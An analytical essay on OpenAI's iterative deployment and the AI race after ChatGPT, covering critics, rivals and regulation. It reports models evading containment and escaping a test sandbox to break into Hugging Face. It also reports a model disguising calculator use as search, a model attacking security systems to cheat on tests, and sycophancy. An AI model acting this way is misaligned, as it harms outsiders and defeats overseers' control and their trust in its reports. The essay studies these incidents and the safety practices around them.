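Brundage has the stronger argument. OpenAI let some journalists try a demonstration version, then released part of the model, and months later released all of it, which is iterative deployment. OpenAI also seems to have softened its text. Mowshowitz quoted the company as saying it "didn't release the model", but the page now has the word "initially" in that sentence.

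Brundage feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof that would require anyone with a concern to show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Without it, the company would "just keep shipping". GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that in advance. Critics at the time wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model at once, and a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

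Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, provided that a company uses it partly to work out when to stop. He also expects abrupt changes between some models, when old precautions will stop working just as new abilities make their failure more dangerous. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the method works best with frequent releases and small changes between them, but doubted that OpenAI's systems would always change so little.

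### Trouble before release

In July 2026 OpenAI reported on a model that could work by itself for very long periods. Only a limited group inside the company had been using it, under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed, including getting around restrictions meant to contain it. Earlier models had usually stopped at such restrictions, but this one often kept trying. A series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

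OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

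OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is good evidence that using a model reveals problems that tests miss. But OpenAI learned this from use by its own staff, so the episode supports cautious internal use at least as much as public release. It also partly supports Yudkowsky, because precautions that had been enough for weaker models failed on a stronger one, though the failure was mild enough to learn from.

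The next day OpenAI disclosed a much more serious case. During internal tests of their hacking ability, its models had escaped the test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) says the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and adds that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been far worse.

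OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model, although the released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that protect its customers to these tests. It also wasn't running its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, and later found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An internal team had seen warning signs in late May, but the company did not respond adequately.

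OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. This partly meets Mowshowitz's condition, since the company used what it learned to decide when to stop, but it stopped only after harming outsiders who had never agreed to take part.

The incident shows a weakness in Brockman's contrast between building AI in secret and releasing it gradually. Before every public release, the model runs privately for a time, and a capable enough model can do damage then. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, takes a view closer to Brockman's. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he says that no single company "working in secret" will solve AI safety, and calls for every defender to have broad access to AI.

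Brockman made a similar case in September, when Stratechery suggested to him that OpenAI had not seemed particularly concerned about cybersecurity. He replied that the tests ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and that the AI had found very creative ways out. He then criticised the instinct to restrict access to models with strong hacking skills. He said the field keeps moving, so defenders lose time if they have to wait for access.

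Hugging Face's experience supports Brockman on access. Fortune (2026) reports that when the company tried to use an AI lab's model against the attack, the model's guardrails hindered its work, and its team turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Wider access might have helped Hugging Face respond faster, but Brockman's answer concerns who should be able to use a finished model. The attack came from inside OpenAI's testing, where the obvious remedies were better isolation and monitoring.

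### Rehearsing a release

If public use teaches developers things that tests miss, they might learn some of them by imitating public use before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and after the release the researchers compared the predicted rates with the real ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

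The test covered kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a standard set of prompts that had caused trouble before. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour tracked, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

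The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was on how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attributed most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real product, which better engineering might fix. They also found that the simulation would have revealed the same behavior in GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, before that model's release.

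The method also makes it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested, which they often can in ordinary tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It flagged simulated conversations at a rate much closer to that for real ones, so a model has less reason to behave unusually well in them.

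These results weaken the claim that developers must release a model to find out how it will behave, but mainly for common faults in familiar uses. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also cannot show what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had. And the method needs conversations from an earlier release. When Williams and colleagues used public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead, their predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

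## Did the release of ChatGPT set off a race, and was it responsible?

Anderson's sharpest question in the TED conversation was about how competitors had responded to ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not have rehearsed before the release. He had heard that OpenAI started as a nonprofit check on the big technology companies, able to slow the field down if needed. He said that arguably the opposite had happened. ChatGPT had sent Google, Meta and others scrambling to catch up, and some of them complained that OpenAI was forcing them to release AI "without proper guardrails or we die". He asked Brockman to make the case that this was responsible and not reckless.

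Brockman replied that OpenAI thought about such questions all the time and would not always get them right. He then repeated his case against building in secret and for public debate. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks OpenAI should have kept ChatGPT in the laboratory until it was perfect, but Brockman never said whether other companies were cutting corners, or what OpenAI should do if they were. He came closest to discussing OpenAI's rivals with his point about industry-wide progress, which implies that they would have reached the same stage anyway.

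### What OpenAI was founded to do

OpenAI's documents support only part of Anderson's story. *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), by Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever, describes a nonprofit that would share its research and put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. It does not mention policing large companies or slowing anyone down. Brockman and Sutskever hoped to have a leading research institution in place by the time human-level AI came within reach.

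The founders' wording on safety has since changed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the original text, in which they wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website reads "as possible".

Sam Altman's private correspondence is closer to what Anderson had heard. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. That plan may have been well meant, but it still meant racing Google.

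In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development might become a competition with no time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. The promise applied only late in AGI development and only to that kind of rival. In the meantime, OpenAI held that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

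### The promise to change course

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, two months before the talk, defended gradual release much as Brockman would at TED. It also addressed a possibility he left out, stating that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because releases were "accelerating an unsafe race". The company did not explain how anyone would measure such a shift, and it left the judgement to itself.

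The blogger Scott Alexander answered in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten. He compared OpenAI's position to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, while pumping oil as usual until then. He allowed that OpenAI's position was more believable, since early chatbots do little harm themselves. But he objected that they "burn timeline", bringing dangerous AI closer and leaving researchers less time to learn to control it. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would cut the time left from twenty years to eight. Alexander suspected that they had overreacted. The forecast also doesn't show how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

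He also tried to reconstruct why OpenAI might think speed was safe. One reason was a version of the overhang argument. Another was that an early scare from a weak AI would prompt governments to act in time. The most important was about OpenAI's lead. If a careful company is two years ahead of careless ones, it can use those two years now to study chatbots that say rude words, or later to study systems that could design weapons. The second use is better, so the company should move quickly now and save its lead for later.

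The reasoning is valid if the lead lasts, but Alexander doubted it would, because competitors had matched each of OpenAI's advances within months. He has been right so far. By the third anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the lead had changed hands so often that Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* compared the race to musical chairs.

Alexander also objected that the case for gradual release does not justify this pace. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI launched ChatGPT and, 104 days later, GPT-4.

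He still welcomed the charter and wanted firmer commitments. He asked who would decide what counts as AGI, or which rivals share OpenAI's values. These questions matter more now because Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. If he is right, Anthropic must have been close too, since its models are about as strong, yet the two companies kept competing. OpenAI may think that it got there first, or that Anthropic does not qualify, but the charter gives outsiders no way to check. Altman (2026), *Our principles*, does not include the promise to stop competing. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI has to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

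### What the rivals did

Kevin Roose reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) that Google had declared a "code red" and fast-tracked many of its AI products. Microsoft agreed to a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and in February 2023 launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, which soon drew criticism for threatening users. Alexander guessed that Microsoft had taken a rough draft of GPT-4 and skipped safety steps that OpenAI would have taken, though he called this total guesswork. Bing is good evidence of haste but weaker evidence for the complaint Anderson relayed, because Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and its survival was not at stake.

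The clearest account of corner-cutting is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was then on OpenAI's board. According to the paper, OpenAI's competitors tried to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a "green lane" to release products faster.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote about costly signals, which are promises or actions that are easier to believe because the sender gives something up. They compared OpenAI with Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees. Anthropic had an early version of its Claude model before ChatGPT came out but did not release it. NDTV reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he wanted to avoid an arms race and that the company lost its chance to lead the market by waiting. Imbrie,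 Daniels and Toner saw that loss as the reason to take Anthropic's restraint seriously. OpenAI had also sent a signal by publishing a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but they thought the excitement over ChatGPT had overshadowed it.

The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 contains a better answer to Anderson than Brockman's. OpenAI wrote there that racing could lower safety standards and hasten the arrival of powerful AI, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before launch. Expert forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk, as would a quieter publicity campaign. OpenAI did not wait another six months. By the time Brockman spoke, the company had studied its effect on rivals and had advice on how to reduce it.

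ChatGPT also prompted calls to slow AI development, as Capelouto (2023) noted in *ChatGPT turns 1 today*. The best known was a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. It asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that developers might "at some point" need outside review and limits on computing, and said that point had come.

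### Would they have released them anyway?

OpenAI's defenders can reply that the race would have started anyway. Meta had already released a chatbot called BlenderBot in 2022, which flopped, and another system, Galactica, which it withdrew after three days, and Anthropic had Claude. Rivals complained to Roose that the technology behind ChatGPT was not very new, and some of OpenAI's executives had feared that another company would launch a chatbot first.

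But a company can have a model without planning to release it to the public. Before ChatGPT, the public record suggested that chatbots embarrassed their makers and attracted few users. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, which showed every competitor how much demand there was. They could not have learned that from the models in their own laboratories.

Google's internal launch plans and review schedules from before 30 November 2022 could settle much of this. If Google already meant to release a chatbot in the spring of 2023 and kept to its usual reviews, ChatGPT changed little. The more Google brought the date forward and shortened the reviews, the more ChatGPT changed. If reviews also got shorter for Google products unrelated to chatbots, that would suggest some other cause. The strongest public evidence that ChatGPT sped up releases is the green lane, because a company does not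 need a new fast track for products that are already on schedule. Most likely, rival chatbots were already on their way, and ChatGPT brought them out sooner and with less checking.

### Why did OpenAI launch it?

Whether the launch was reckless depends partly on what OpenAI expected, and people there have given several accounts. At TED, Brockman said that one reason for the launch was to help the public become literate in the technology. Roose's sources, who worked at OpenAI or knew its inner workings, described executives who worried about being upstaged and wanted feedback to improve GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 the executives told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks, and it took thirteen days. According to a February 2023 Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025), Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 and came back to it only after more specialised products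 failed to catch on inside the company. Brockman told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it."

In September 2026 he gave Stratechery a more practical reason for releasing ChatGPT. GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022, and OpenAI wanted to practise serving a language model to large numbers of people before launching GPT-4. He did not expect people to love the older model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had been paying around 200 testers to use.

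These reasons are compatible, but public literacy was more a result of the launch than a reason for it. Staff who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). OpenAI is unlikely to have released ChatGPT mainly to educate the world if its staff expected so few people to try it.

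The low expectations also help OpenAI's defence. It did not knowingly start a race with ChatGPT, and customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, in other products. But many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise ChatGPT had launched, so the company was poorly placed to notice if it had misjudged the effect. GPT-4 is the fairer test of OpenAI's responsibility. OpenAI held that model for about six months, much longer than a reckless company would have, but released it after Google's code red and when it already had the forecasters' advice.

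### Critics at the conference

MediaPost called Brockman's talk essentially "'move fast and break things' 2.0", after Facebook's old motto. That description fits the thirteen-day rush to release ChatGPT better than it fits the release of GPT-4.

Gary Marcus's call for global oversight deals with the race directly. In *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (Marcus, 2023), he proposed that a neutral nonprofit regulate AI with support from governments, big business and society. A company that fears being left behind can wait if its rivals have to wait too, and a common regulator could make them. Marcus did not get the regulator he proposed, but a year later he was pleased with the progress towards global governance at the UN and the Council of Europe.

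By then Marcus had also gone back over the 2023 talks and concluded that neither the optimists' grand claims nor the extinction Yudkowsky warned of had come true. He thought the best calibrated speakers were the realists, Yejin Choi and himself. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He complained that OpenAI's image generator could not manage the alphabet and that Sal Khan's AI tutor got basic maths wrong. But at TED in 2025 Anderson showed a diagram by a newer OpenAI model, explaining the difference between intelligence and consciousness, that astounded him, and in 2026 GPT-6 Astra helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Marcus's warning about bad actors has held up better, and so has his broader complaint that these systems are unreliable, since leading models still often guess when they lack the facts.

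### Has OpenAI held back since?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One of them called the change reckless, the same word Anderson used, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The testers who complained were in a good position to judge the change, though shorter tests are not always worse, because software can now do work that once took people weeks.

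On stage at TED that same week, Anderson put to Altman the technology critic Tristan Harris's argument that AI companies all think the race is inevitable and so feel they must try to win it. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Altman called the idea of a crazy sprint a caricature. He said companies delay products and hold back abilities all the time, and that if OpenAI were rushing things out, its record would show it. Two weeks later, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users and had to withdraw it.

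Altman had also changed his mind about regulation. He had once told the US Senate that a new agency should license powerful AI, but he said he had since learned more about how government works and no longer thought this quite the right policy. He still wanted outside safety tests for very advanced models, perhaps under a framework that the companies designed themselves. When Anderson proposed a small summit to agree on safety lines, Altman said he was much more interested in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted, but those users cannot negotiate an agreement between OpenAI and Google.

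The best evidence of restraint came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading AI company had previously slowed a model's development over such concerns. OpenAI later confirmed the "critical" rating, which means that with suitable tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

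OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what the company did with the time. OpenAI had paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in. Part of it resumed two weeks later under stricter controls, and the largest postponed run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests. When people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then gave both models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself.

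Astra came out on 3 September, in the same week as updates from Anthropic, Meta and Google. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days. That gap was too short for OpenAI to learn much from the first group, so the staging mattered mainly for the most dangerous hacking abilities, which OpenAI limited to a small circle of testers. The delay before release is more impressive, because OpenAI held back its most important product for several weeks while its competitors were preparing theirs. But it did so only after its models had broken into another company, and its safety framework required the delay.

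Anthropic, which once gave up a lead to avoid a race, has moved the other way. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, arguing that the world could be less safe if one careful developer stopped while careless ones continued. Under the new policy, it will delay a potentially catastrophic model only while it believes it has a significant lead, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

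### Outside checks

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (The Next Web, August 2026). In the United States, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with the White House (Reuters, December 2026). OpenAI announced in November that four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company as assessors. They can publish what they find, including evidence that OpenAI is cutting corners, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Of these measures, only the European rules can force OpenAI's rivals to delay a release as well, and only in Europe.
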